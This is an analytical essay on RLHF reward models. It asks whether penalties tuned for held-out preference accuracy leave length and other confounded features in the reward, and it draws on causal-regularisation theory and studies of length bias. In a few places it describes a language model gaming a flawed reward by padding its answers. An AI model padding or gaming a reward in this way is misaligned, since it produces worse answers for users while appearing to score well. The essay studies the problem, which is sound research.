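# Does regularisation tuned for held-out preference accuracy leave confounded features in reward models?

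## Reward models, preference data and the claim in question

A reward model scores responses to prompts, and developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement. People compare a limited number of responses, developers fit the reward model so that the preferred responses score higher, and a training algorithm then adjusts a language model until its responses earn high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Mistakes in the reward carry over to the language model. If long responses happened to win more comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model will then write long responses whether or not the extra words help.

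A result about regularisation in causal learning theory offers one explanation of why such features survive training. Regularisation keeps a model's weights small so that it does not fit noise, and developers can choose how much to apply by testing predictions on held-out data. According to the result, when there are hidden common causes, the amount that predicts best is too small for recovering causal effects. Whether this applies to reward models depends on how developers fit them and choose among them.

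### From comparisons to scores

A preference comparison begins with a prompt x and two responses, A and B. A rater reads both and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into a probability for that choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Fitting the model makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted deep networks with this loss to people's choices between two short video clips of a simulated robot or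 an Atari game. Reward models for text use the same formula.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the formula by assuming that every response has a fixed utility, that each rater misjudges it by a personal bias, and that the difference between two such biases follows the same logistic distribution for all responses. These assumptions don't allow for a bias that raters share, such as one towards longer answers, so the fitted score counts any such bias as utility.

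The formula uses only differences in score, so adding an amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the result. Sun and colleagues stress that a typical dataset compares each response only once. A chess federation can estimate a separate rating for each player from many games, but a single comparison is not enough to rate a response this way. Its score has to be based on features it shares with other responses.

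Suppose the features are fixed in advance. Let φ(x, y) be a list of numbers describing response y to prompt x, and let the score be a weighted sum w·φ(x, y). The difference between two responses' scores is then w·d, where d is the difference between their lists, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes an ordinary logistic regression on d. Sun and colleagues credit this reduction to Springall (1973). Modern reward models keep part of this structure. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as having a small linear layer on top of a language model's final hidden state, although training usually changes the features too.

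### Ridge, weight decay and early stopping

With fixed features and a ridge penalty, the loss over n comparisons is

L(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(w·dᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where dᵢ is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The first term rewards agreement with the raters. The second charges for the sum of squared weights, and the penalty strength λ sets the price. Logistic regression needs some such brake. When there are at least as many independent features as comparisons, some set of weights orders every training pair correctly, and scaling those weights up always lowers the first term further. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, show that gradient descent left to run in this situation sends the weights to infinity, with badly calibrated probabilities as a result.

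Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step, which has a similar effect to a ridge penalty. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove that for plain stochastic gradient descent with step size η, shrinking the weights by a fraction δ per step is the same as a ridge penalty with λ = δ/η. For optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight according to its past gradients, no ridge penalty reproduces weight decay exactly.

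Early stopping ends training before the weights have had time to grow. Wu and colleagues compare training for t steps of size η, starting from zero, with a ridge penalty of λ = 1/(ηt). For any smooth convex loss, the ratio of the two weight vectors' norms is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between the vectors is at most 45 degrees. Early stopping is therefore similar to ridge, but these bounds still allow the two methods to treat length very differently. One vector could put all its weight on a quality feature while the other splits its weight equally between quality and length.

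An invented example shows why the balance between the weights matters. Suppose a reward model gives 0.8 points for a correct answer and 0.3 points per hundred words. A correct answer of 100 words then outscores a wrong one of 300 words by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 55%. Halving both weights reduces the lead to 0.1 points and the prediction to 52.5%, but doesn't change the order of these or any other two answers. Reducing only the length weight, to 0.1, increases the lead to 0.6 points.

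### Choosing a penalty by held-out accuracy

Held-out preference accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons that the reward model orders as the rater did. These comparisons come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines the accuracy as an average over the held-out set, with one point for each pair in which the chosen response scores higher and half a point for a tie.

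A developer choosing λ this way sets aside some of the comparisons, fits the reward model to the rest at several penalty strengths, and keeps the λ whose fit is most accurate on the comparisons set aside. Cross-validation repeats this with different portions held out and averages the results. Accuracy depends only on the sign of w·d, so a penalty that shrinks all weights in the same proportion does not change it. Ridge generally changes the weights' relative sizes, because it shrinks most along the directions in which the comparisons carry least information, and λ can affect accuracy only through these changes.

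Pairwise accuracy is still in common use. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark covering 24 model configurations, reports it along with a stricter score, which requires the preferred response to beat every alternative, and a test of whether rankings stay the same when the prompt is reworded. It is less certain how well accuracy predicts the performance of the language model trained afterwards. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two in a synthetic setting, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce language models that performed quite differently.

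### Why preference data are observational

In an experiment, the investigator assigns the variable whose effect is being tested, ideally at random. Preference data have one such variable, the order in which the rater sees the two responses. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses human comparisons with randomised order, and people pick the second response almost exactly half the time. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an annotated dataset, preferences by contrast differed by 5.1% between the two positions. The raters may have had a positional habit, or stronger models may have written the second response more often, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which has 40,476 comparisons, reports a slight imbalance and gives the same two possible explanations.

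Randomising the order of the responses does not randomise their properties, such as length. An answer's length depends on the prompt, the model that wrote it and how much there was to say, and each of these can also affect the rating. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this in terms of clinical trials. The prompt and its two responses are a treatment, and the probability that a given rater receives a given treatment is often unknown.

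Their main example is based on the fact that users often rate responses to their own prompts. Medical experts ask about niche topics, receive detailed answers full of jargon, and like the detail. Expertise is then a confounder, a hidden common cause of both the answer's features and its rating. Detail therefore correlates with approval more strongly in such data than it would if someone added detail to answers for randomly chosen users.

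Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the rarity of answers that are both complete and succinct as a separate difficulty. Few comparisons show the two features together, so there is little evidence for how a reward model should divide credit between them. More data helps with this problem but, if it is of the same kind, does not remove a hidden common cause.

### Response length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues made length the standard example of a confounded feature. They fitted reward models to three datasets and trained language models against them with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The base models were Llama models with seven billion parameters, so the figures are dated. Responses grew longer in all three settings. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from the added length, they sorted responses by length into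 bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and measured the gain within each bin, where length hardly varies.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | human raters | upvotes on a question site | generated by a language model |
| Mean length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain left within length bins | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
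| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Held-out accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| The same after balancing the data by length | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT, a dataset of long-form answers to open questions, nearly all the gain in reward came with longer responses. Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula based only on length. The model trained on this formula won 56% of comparisons against the starting model on WebGPT, while the model trained on the learned reward won 58%. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models prompted to imitate human annotators judged the comparisons, and the researchers warn that these models may themselves favour longer responses.

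The last two rows are the most relevant to tuning. The researchers balanced the data by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length, and held-out accuracy fell in every dataset. Having less training data may explain part of the fall, but a developer choosing between the two reward models by accuracy would still have kept the one fitted to unbalanced data. The researchers avoided this trade-off by adding comparisons between a response to the prompt and a response to an unrelated prompt, which lowered the correlation between length and reward while accuracy held steady or rose slightly.

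Rewarding length is not necessarily a mistake. Singhal and colleagues grant that longer answers may be more informative, in which case length deserves some credit. The pattern has persisted since the models of 2023. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) still cites length as a recurring example of the spurious correlations that reward models learn.

### The argument in four premises

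Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, argued that ridge penalties can reduce the effect of confounding even with unlimited data, when there is no sampling noise to guard against. He added that cross-validation is "pointless" for choosing the size of the penalty, since the held-out data contain the same confounding as the training data. Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, turned the idea into a theorem about linear regression with hidden common causes. A similar argument can be made about reward models.

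1. Ratings are confounded by features such as length.
2. Under confounding, the penalty that best recovers causal effects is stronger than the penalty that predicts best.
3. Developers tune reward models for prediction.
4. Reward models resemble the linear model behind premise 2.

Each premise can fail on its own. Raters may like long answers, in which case length has a real effect on ratings. The problem is then rater bias, which a perfect estimate of causal effects on ratings would preserve. Vankadara and colleagues prove premise 2 only for squared error, uncorrelated features of equal variance and positive confounding strength, which occurs when causal and confounding weights point in unrelated directions. Premise 3 holds only loosely, since Christiano and colleagues adjusted their ridge penalty to keep held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, which limits overfitting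 but does not search for the highest accuracy. Premise 4 may fail because a reward model built on a language model learns its own features and fits choices with a logistic loss.

People who accept the argument may conclude that tuning for accuracy leaves length in the reward, and that more of the same regularisation would remove it. The first conclusion needs little of the theory. If length helps to predict held-out choices, selecting for accuracy favours reward models that use it, whatever the penalty and even without one. It remains to show that these models give length too much weight relative to quality, which depends on the role length plays in the ratings.

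The second conclusion needs all four premises and a further step that they don't supply. Premise 2 is about the total error across all weights, and a stronger penalty can lower that total while length's share of the reward stays the same or grows. In the invented example, halving both weights could bring them closer to their causal values overall, but the reward model would still rank every pair of answers the same way.

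## What it means for length to drive ratings without causing quality

The argument's premise is that features such as length confound ratings. In all three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer response won more often than not, but such a correlation can arise in several ways, some of which involve no confounding. To tell them apart, we can ask how changing a response's length would affect its rating and, separately, its quality.

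Quality is what developers want the reward to measure, such as whether an answer is correct and useful. A rating is a person's reaction to the answer, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two responses. Suppose someone asks how much tax they owe. An accountant can check the answer's quality by redoing the calculation, while a user who finds the answer convincing and clicks the thumbs-up produces a rating. Ratings are useful because they usually agree with quality, but a change to the answer can change one without changing the other.

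### Four causal structures

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Four simple graphs all lead to a correlation between length and ratings.

In the graph for a hidden common cause, arrows run from the hidden cause to length and to the rating, but none runs from length to the rating. The user's aim could be such a cause. Somebody exploring a hobby asks open-ended questions, gets long answers and rates them generously, while somebody with a deadline asks for a single figure, gets a short answer and rates it strictly. Long answers then have higher ratings even though neither user cares about length. Prompt difficulty may have the opposite effect, if hard prompts lead to long answers and frustrated users.

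Comparing two responses removes part of this problem. Both answer the same prompt for the same user, so the user's generous mood raises both scores equally and doesn't affect the difference between them. A hidden cause confounds comparisons only if it affects both the gap in length and the choice. Prompt difficulty would be such a cause if hard prompts led one of two models to write much longer responses and also led raters, who could not check either answer, to trust that model's confident tone.

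Length can also correlate with quality without affecting either quality or the rating. In this case, the writer's skill affects both length and quality, and quality affects the rating. For example, a strong model works through a problem in ten lines while a weak model guesses in two, and the rater picks the ten-line answer because it is correct. If the reward model cannot detect correctness, skill acts as a hidden common cause of length and rating. If it can, length does not improve the prediction, although a penalised fit may still shift some weight from correctness to length (leakage).

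When raters are biased toward length, length affects their ratings directly but does not affect quality. For example, a rater in a hurry takes a long response as a sign of effort and picks it.

Finally, a longer answer may be better because it contains more information. The causal arrows then run from length to information, from information to quality, and from quality to the rating. For example, an answer about descaling a kettle is longer and more useful if it includes how much vinegar to use and how often to rinse.

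### Padding a response

Suppose an editor pads a response by restating each point in different words. If the correlation between length and ratings comes from the user's aim, the rating stays the same, because padding does not change the aim. The rating also stays the same if the rater was responding to correctness or information, since padding changes neither. It rises only if the correlation comes from rater bias. Quality does not improve in any of the four cases, and it may fall slightly because the reader has more to get through.

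Padding therefore detects rater bias but does not distinguish between the other three structures. Asking the writer for a longer answer, without specifying what to add, helps identify one of them. If greater length leads the writer to include more information, both quality and rating will rise.

| Structure | Arrows behind the correlation | Effect of padding | Effect of asking for a longer answer |
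|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden common cause | aim → length, aim → rating | none | none |
| Correlation with quality | skill → length, skill → quality → rating | none | none |
| Rater bias | length → rating | rating rises, quality does not | rating rises, quality does not |
| Informative length | length → information → quality → rating | none | both rise |

Real data probably mix all four. A simple model shows how they add up. Let ΔL be the difference in length between two responses and ΔQ the difference in quality, and suppose that the rater's preference for one over the other is

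s = a·ΔQ + b·ΔL + U

where a is how much the rater values quality, b is the rater bias and U is everything else that affects the preference, including hidden causes. If someone fits s by linear regression on length alone, with plenty of data, the weight on length comes out as

w = b + a·Cov(ΔQ, ΔL)/Var(ΔL) + Cov(U, ΔL)/Var(ΔL)

The term b is rater bias. The middle term covers both the link between length and quality that runs through information and the link that only reflects the writer's skill. The last term comes from hidden common causes that do not act through quality. A logistic fit to choices does not separate as cleanly into these three terms, but the same sources contribute to it.

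### Why removing confounding leaves rater bias in place

Suppose each extra unit of length causes c units of quality. The causal effect of length on the preference is then b + a·c. A perfect causal analysis of ratings would recover this sum and remove everything due to hidden causes or the writer's skill. But a reward for quality alone would give length only a·c. The analysis would not remove the difference, the rater bias b, because it is a real effect on ratings.

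The invented reward model from earlier gives 0.8 points for a correct answer and 0.3 points per hundred words. Even if the length weight came entirely from rater bias, an experimenter could confirm it by padding responses chosen at random. Random choice rules out hidden common causes, so 0.3 would be the correct causal weight for predicting ratings. But a wrong answer with 300 words of padding would outscore an unpadded correct answer by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 points. A language model trained on this reward would learn to pad, and better causal estimates of the ratings would not prevent this.

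The phrase "drives ratings without causing quality" describes rater bias, whereas the theory of Janzing and of Vankadara and colleagues is about hidden common causes. The theory compares the fitted weights with the features' effects on the recorded outcome, which for a reward model is the rating. If rater bias were the only problem, confounding strength (the part of the fitted signal that comes from confounding) would be zero, and the theory would give no reason to penalise more than prediction requires. The argument about regularisation therefore requires evidence of hidden common causes, and showing that people like long answers is not enough.

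### When users rate answers to their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue most directly that preference data can have hidden common causes, using the example of medical experts who like detailed answers. Three standard assumptions from research on treatment effects would allow a reward model to generalise beyond the users who produced the data. Consistency means the recorded choice is the one the rater would make whenever they saw that prompt with those responses. Unconfoundedness means no hidden factor affects both what a rater sees and what the rater prefers. Overlap means every kind of rater has some chance of seeing every kind of prompt and response. Experts who rate answers to their own questions violate unconfoundedness, and if other users never see such answers, overlap fails too.

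Some invented numbers show how large the error could be. Suppose experts make up 20% of users and value detail at 1 point, while everyone else mildly dislikes it, at −0.25 points. Averaged over all users, detail is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. But if experts supply 80% of the comparisons in which one response is more detailed, the average in the data is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75. A reward model trained without using rater identity would give detail a weight of about 0.75, although its average value to users is zero.

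Detail affects the experts' ratings, so this differs from the textbook case of a hidden common cause. The estimate is right only for experts. Shrinking the weight would bring it closer to the population average but further from what the experts want, whereas a reward model that took the type of user as an input could serve both groups.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show experimentally that naive reward models can fail and that methods inspired by causal inference can make them more robust. They also recommend targeted interventions during data collection, because observational data have limits that better modelling cannot remove. Their results show that user-specific confounding can damage a reward model, but not how much of the length weight in existing reward models comes from it.

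User-specific confounding also depends on how developers collect the data. If a company assigns prompts and responses to paid raters at random, a rater's expertise or aims cannot have influenced the length of the answers. Skilled writers may still write longer answers, however, and raters may still be biased towards length. User-specific confounding is more plausible in logs from a deployed product, where people ask their own questions and decide whether to respond.

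### Clicks, copies and upvotes

Product logs also lack feedback from most users. In *CausalRM* (2026), Wang, Pan and colleagues study reward models trained on clicks, copies and upvotes, and distinguish two sources of error. Some feedback is noisy because users click by mistake or their clicks don't reflect what they think. The sample is also selective, since users respond more often when they feel strongly about an answer.

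CausalRM handles noise and selection separately. For noise, it models how the errors arise and adjusts the loss to make it equivalent to the loss on clean feedback. For selection, it estimates the propensity, which is the probability that a user gives feedback on a particular response, and weights each record by the inverse of that probability. Suppose users give feedback on 2% of casual replies and 20% of drafted reports. If users see equal numbers of each, the log will contain ten times as many records for reports. Giving each casual reply a weight of 50 and each report a weight of 5 restores the balance. This works only if the propensity model includes the relevant causes. For example, if a user's mood makes them more likely both to give feedback and to approve, but the log doesn't record mood, the weights will not remove its influence.

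Wang and colleagues report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, for language models trained with the resulting rewards. They fitted and tested the reward models on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, three datasets with explicit ratings. These results support using the method to recover user preferences from poor feedback, but they provide little evidence about length. The method still estimates what users prefer, so if users prefer padded answers, an unbiased estimate will include that preference.

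In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that a user copies a response only if the user likes it and is in the habit of acting on such responses. They write this as Y = Y*·T, where Y is 1 if the user copies the response, Y* is 1 if the user likes it, and T is 1 if the user acts. A user may therefore like a response without copying it. For example, people often copy factual answers into their notes but rarely copy a friendly conversation, even if they enjoyed it.

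Training a reward model on whether users copy a response could easily make it favour length. Suppose that users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of conversational replies, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only one in twenty of the replies they like. They will copy 30% of all factual answers and 3% of all replies. A reward model that treats every uncopied response as a failure would score factual answers as if users liked them ten times as often. If factual answers are also longer, length would predict copying without affecting what users like, and the reward model may attribute some of the difference to length.

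The method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability that the user likes each response and the probability that the user acts. It then treats each uncopied response as partly liked and partly disliked, in proportion to these estimates. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the estimated proportions are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the log gives only the product of the two probabilities. A copying rate of 30% could mean that users like 60% of the answers and act on half of those, or that they like 30% and always act. Distinguishing these cases requires further assumptions about the two probabilities. For their experiments, the researchers took explicit ratings, hid some of them by simulating whether users acted, and tested the reward models against the original ratings. They therefore knew the correct preferences, which the operator of a real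 product would not.

### Information or mere words

The most useful evidence on length itself comes from experiments that change the response. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the appeal of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they measure by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. They hypothesise that the two add up to what they call quality.

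The researchers tested this on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and judged the comparisons. When the researchers pasted the same response three times, its information mass stayed the same and its win rate fell below 50%. Responses full of broad, unrelated detail had a similar information mass to the originals and also clearly lost to them. Detailed answers beat the originals, and concise answers lost to them.

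Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write answers within set word limits. The win rate rose from 20.7% for answers that averaged 146 words to 71.2% for answers that averaged 708 words. It then fell to 67.0% at 913 words, even though information mass was still rising. They attribute the fall to lower desirability, such as weaker consistency. A single length weight cannot reproduce this rise and fall, because it adds the same amount for every extra word.

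Human raters showed a similar preference for detail. Twenty-five people who worked in technology or research and knew language models well compared the answers, five for each part of the dataset. Against the standard reference answers, GPT-4's detailed answers won 61.6% of comparisons and its concise answers won 10.8%. When the researchers instead chose reference answers in the same length range as the answer being tested, the detailed answers' win rate fell to 56.0%, which cut their lead over 50% by about half. This drop does not measure rater bias, because longer reference answers also contain more information.

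A more basic limit of these experiments is that Hu and colleagues define quality by how well the annotator thinks a response addresses the instruction. This report calls that a rating. Under their definition, details that impress annotators count towards quality even if they are irrelevant or wrong. The experiments give good evidence that informative length raises ratings, but to show that it raises quality, someone would need to check whether the extra information was correct and useful.

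The evidence from padding is less consistent. Pasting a response three times is crude padding that any attentive judge will notice. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes an earlier experiment that used subtler padding, with language models as annotators. The experimenters took a response that contained a list and added a paraphrased copy of the list at the start. The annotators preferred the longer version, although it contained nothing new. This is what we would expect if raters are biased towards length, and it suggests that padding works best when it looks like additional content.

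Language models and people may also differ in how strongly they favour length. Hu and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 chose a long answer to a simple question about whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred the short one. Overall, though, GPT-4 as a judge gave both its own detailed answers and its own concise ones higher win rates than people did, by 4.2 and 5.2 percentage points respectively. If the only difference were a stronger preference for length, it should have given the concise answers a lower win rate than people did.

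Preferred responses are longer in some datasets but not in others. Hu and colleagues examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen responses were generally longer than the rejected ones. *Peering Through Preferences* collected rankings from people and from a language model, and found no noticeable difference in average length between preferred and unpreferred responses. It suggests this may be because the experimental set-ups differed. If so, the correlation between length and preference cannot come only from a fixed human taste for long text.

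All ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested gave their highest average score to detailed answers and their lowest to concise ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) came closer to the padding experiment by holding correctness fixed. On school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer first with a correct one and then with a more verbose version of the correct one. The verbose answers averaged 477 words, against 171 for the ordinary correct answers and 184 for the incorrect ones.

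An older reward model was no better than chance at ordinary lengths but usually picked the correct answer when that answer was verbose. Several newer ones, however, became less accurate when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this can introduce a bias against length. The experiment measures the effect of length on the reward, not on human raters, but it shows that the length weight can be too low as well as too high. Developers therefore cannot assume that shrinking it improves the model.

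The evidence is strongest for informative length, at least as a cause of higher ratings. The paraphrased lists directly support rater bias, but the annotators there were language models, and cruder padding lowered ratings. Length very likely also correlates with the writer's skill, although none of these experiments isolates that. The regularisation theory requires hidden common causes, which could plausibly arise in product logs, but there is no good estimate of how large they are for length. The first premise is therefore possible but unproven in the form the argument needs.

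### What comparisons alone cannot separate

More comparisons of the same kind would not show whether length improves quality or only raises ratings. Two groups of raters could each add 0.3 points for every extra hundred words, one because long text impresses them and the other because the added words contain information worth that much to the reader. If the responses are otherwise alike, both groups choose the longer response equally often at every difference in length. Reward models fitted to the two groups would therefore have the same weights and held-out accuracy, although the length weight should be zero for the first group and 0.3 for the second.

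Data beyond ordinary comparisons can separate the causal structures. Human raters could compare responses with padded versions of themselves, which would measure rater bias directly. Some researchers add such edited pairs to the training data. For tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics or programming, developers can measure quality without asking a rater. Randomly assigning prompts to raters deals with hidden causes on the user's side.

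Methods meant to separate causes automatically also need such information, or an assumption in its place. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) introduces a different method, also called CausalRM. It assumes that a reward model's internal representation can be divided into factors that should affect the reward and factors that should not. Compared with the other reward models tested, its reward changed more when the researchers altered the final answer to a mathematics problem, and it was less sensitive to length. In mathematics, it is clear that the final answer matters and length does not. But in an explanation or a piece of advice, the same sentence can be padding for one reader and useful information for another, so which factors should affect the reward depends on the reader.

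## Why the linear confounded model calls for a stronger penalty

When causal information is missing, one can instead assume that the mechanisms behind the data are unrelated. Vankadara and colleagues make this assumption in a linear model to support the argument's second premise, that recovering causal effects takes a stronger penalty than predicting well. A short calculation shows where the result comes from, how much a stronger penalty can achieve, and when a weaker one would be better.

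### A linear model with hidden causes

In the model, a list of hidden causes z affects both the features x and the outcome y:

x = Mz

y = x·β + z·α + ε

For a reward model, x would contain features such as length, and y would be a numerical rating. The matrix M describes how the hidden causes affect the features. The causal weights β are the effects of the features on the rating, α contains the direct effects of the hidden causes on the rating, and ε is noise. The hidden causes are independent of one another, and there are at least as many of them as features.

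Because the features depend on z, they also help to predict z·α. With unlimited data, least squares therefore finds the weights

β̃ = β + Γ

where Γ is the confounding part. If hobbyists get long answers and rate generously, as in the earlier example, Γ can have a positive entry for length although its entry in β is zero.

Vankadara and colleagues compare two kinds of error. The statistical risk of a set of weights is its expected squared error on new data from the same source. The causal risk is its expected squared error when someone sets the features by intervention, which breaks their link with z. The interventions draw feature values from the original distribution, so responses would still have realistic lengths, but length would no longer depend on the user's aim. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the risks of a weight vector b are

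statistical risk = ‖b − β̃‖² + noise

causal risk = ‖b − β‖² + noise

The noise is larger in the causal risk because features set by intervention give no information about the hidden causes. But the choice of weights doesn't affect the noise, so only the first terms, the excess errors, matter here.

Confounding strength measures how much of the fitted signal comes from Γ:

ζ = Γ·β̃ / ‖β̃‖²

If confounding accounts for half of every fitted weight, ζ is 0.5. The data alone do not determine ζ, because a model with no hidden common causes and causal weights β̃ would produce the same distribution of features and outcomes.

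### Unrelated directions in many dimensions

The principle of independent causal mechanisms holds that the processes producing the data carry no information about one another. In the linear model, Vankadara and colleagues take this to mean that the causal and confounding weights point in random directions, with all directions equally likely.

In a plane, two random directions can easily be close together. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.33 for nine features, 0.06 for 300 and 0.016 for 4,096. With many features, β and Γ are therefore nearly orthogonal, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

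‖β̃‖² ≈ ‖β‖² + ‖Γ‖²

ζ ≈ ‖Γ‖² / (‖β‖² + ‖Γ‖²)

The second expression is always between 0 and 1. It is 0 when there is no confounding and 1 when the features have no causal effect.

This reasoning applies to the whole list of weights, so we can infer little from it about any one feature. Length has one causal weight and one confounding weight, which may have the same sign or opposite signs even if they are unrelated. Suppose the causal weight is 2 and the confounding weight is −1. The fitted weight is then 1, which is already too small, and a penalty shrinks it further. A stronger penalty can therefore lower the total error across thousands of weights while making many of them less accurate.

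### The best penalty with unlimited data

Take uncorrelated features with variance 1 and unlimited data. Ridge regression then minimises ‖b − β̃‖² + λ‖b‖², and setting the derivative to zero gives

b = β̃ / (1 + λ)

Ridge divides every fitted weight by the same number. For prediction, the best penalty is λ = 0, because any shrinkage moves b away from β̃. For causal effects, the best b is the multiple of β̃ that comes closest to β. Projecting β onto β̃ gives the factor β·β̃/‖β̃‖², which equals 1 − ζ. Setting 1/(1 + λ) equal to 1 − ζ gives

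λ = ζ / (1 − ζ)

Suppose β has squared length 3, Γ has squared length 1, and the two are orthogonal. The fitted weights then have squared length 4, so ζ = 0.25 and the best causal penalty is 1/3. This penalty multiplies all weights by 0.75.

Without a penalty, the causal excess error is ‖Γ‖² = 1. The best penalty lowers it to 0.75, of which 0.56 comes from confounding that remains in the weights and 0.19 from shrinking the causal part. The fitted vector points 30 degrees away from the causal one. Ridge can only shorten the fitted vector here, so the ranking of every pair of responses stays the same.

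The same calculation for other values shows that, when β and Γ are orthogonal, the best penalty removes a fraction ζ of the error due to confounding. In this example, a quarter of the signal is confounding, so the best penalty removes a quarter of that error, but it also raises the statistical excess error from 0 to 0.25.

### How far apart the two penalties are

With limited data, some penalty helps prediction too. Vankadara and colleagues study the limit in which the numbers of features and data points grow in proportion. Let γ be the number of features divided by the number of data points, and let SNR be the signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the fitted weights divided by the noise variance. The penalty that predicts best is then

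λ = γ / SNR

Confounding strength does not appear in this formula. Two datasets with the same observed distribution have the same best predictive penalty, even if one has no confounding and the other is heavily confounded.

With 4,096 features, 400,000 comparisons and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the best predictive penalty is 4,096/400,000, or about 0.01. If ζ is 0.25, the condition that Vankadara and colleagues derive for the best causal penalty gives about 0.34, more than 30 times as large. Ignoring sampling error, the predictive penalty removes about 2% of the error due to confounding, while the causal penalty removes 25%. These penalty values are for squared error and can't be used directly with a logistic loss, which has a different scale.

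The two penalties are much closer when data are scarce. With 2,000 comparisons and everything else unchanged, the best predictive penalty is about 2.0 and the best causal penalty about 3.4. A penalty strong enough to control overfitting then also corrects for much of the confounding. The theory therefore predicts the largest relative gap for large datasets, where developers have the least statistical reason to penalise.

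Vankadara and colleagues illustrate the gap with a simulation of 300 features and 30,000 data points, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. They chose the ridge penalty either by cross-validation or by testing on an equally large interventional dataset. The two methods did about equally well without confounding, and the advantage of using interventional data grew as the confounding strength ζ increased. When confounding produced the entire signal, tuning on interventional data led to an infinite penalty, which correctly set all weights to zero.

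### When more confounding means more penalty

A reviewer of Janzing's paper asked whether the penalty adjusted for confounding is always larger than the one chosen by cross-validation. Vankadara and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that the best causal penalty is larger than the best predictive penalty if ζ is positive, equal if it is zero, and smaller if it is negative.

The reason becomes clear from the difference between the two risks. Let u be the average share of the fitted weights that the penalty removes, which rises with λ. The formulas behind the theorem imply that

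causal excess error = statistical excess error + ‖Γ‖² − 2ζ‖β̃‖²u

At the penalty that predicts best, a slight increase in λ hardly changes the statistical error but does increase u. The last term then lowers the causal error if ζ is positive, so a stronger penalty is better. If ζ is negative, the last term raises the causal error, and a weaker penalty is better.

Theorem 6 adds that, for a given observed distribution and a given ratio of features to data, the best causal penalty depends only on ζ and never falls as ζ rises. With unlimited data and uncorrelated features of equal variance, it takes the following values:

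| Confounding strength ζ | Causal weights along the fitted direction, relative to the fitted weights | Best causal penalty λ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 1 or more | 0 or negative | infinite |

When confounding strength is negative, the hidden causes mask part of the features' real effect. Suppose long answers cause higher ratings, but hard prompts lead to both long answers and frustrated users. Least squares then underestimates the effect of length, and shrinking the weight makes the estimate worse. In the first row of the table, a penalty of −1/2 would double the fitted weights, which brings them as close to the causal weights as rescaling can. Zero is the best penalty only if negative ones are ruled out. In the example with 400,000 comparisons, the best penalty is zero or below once ζ falls to about −0.01.

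When ζ is 1 or more, the causal weights are orthogonal to the fitted direction or point against it. Any use of the fitted weights then does harm, so the best policy is to learn nothing from the data. Even at much lower ζ, an unpenalised fit can be worse than assuming no effects. With unlimited data and orthogonal β and Γ, this happens when ζ exceeds 0.5, because the confounding part of the fitted weights is then longer than the causal part.

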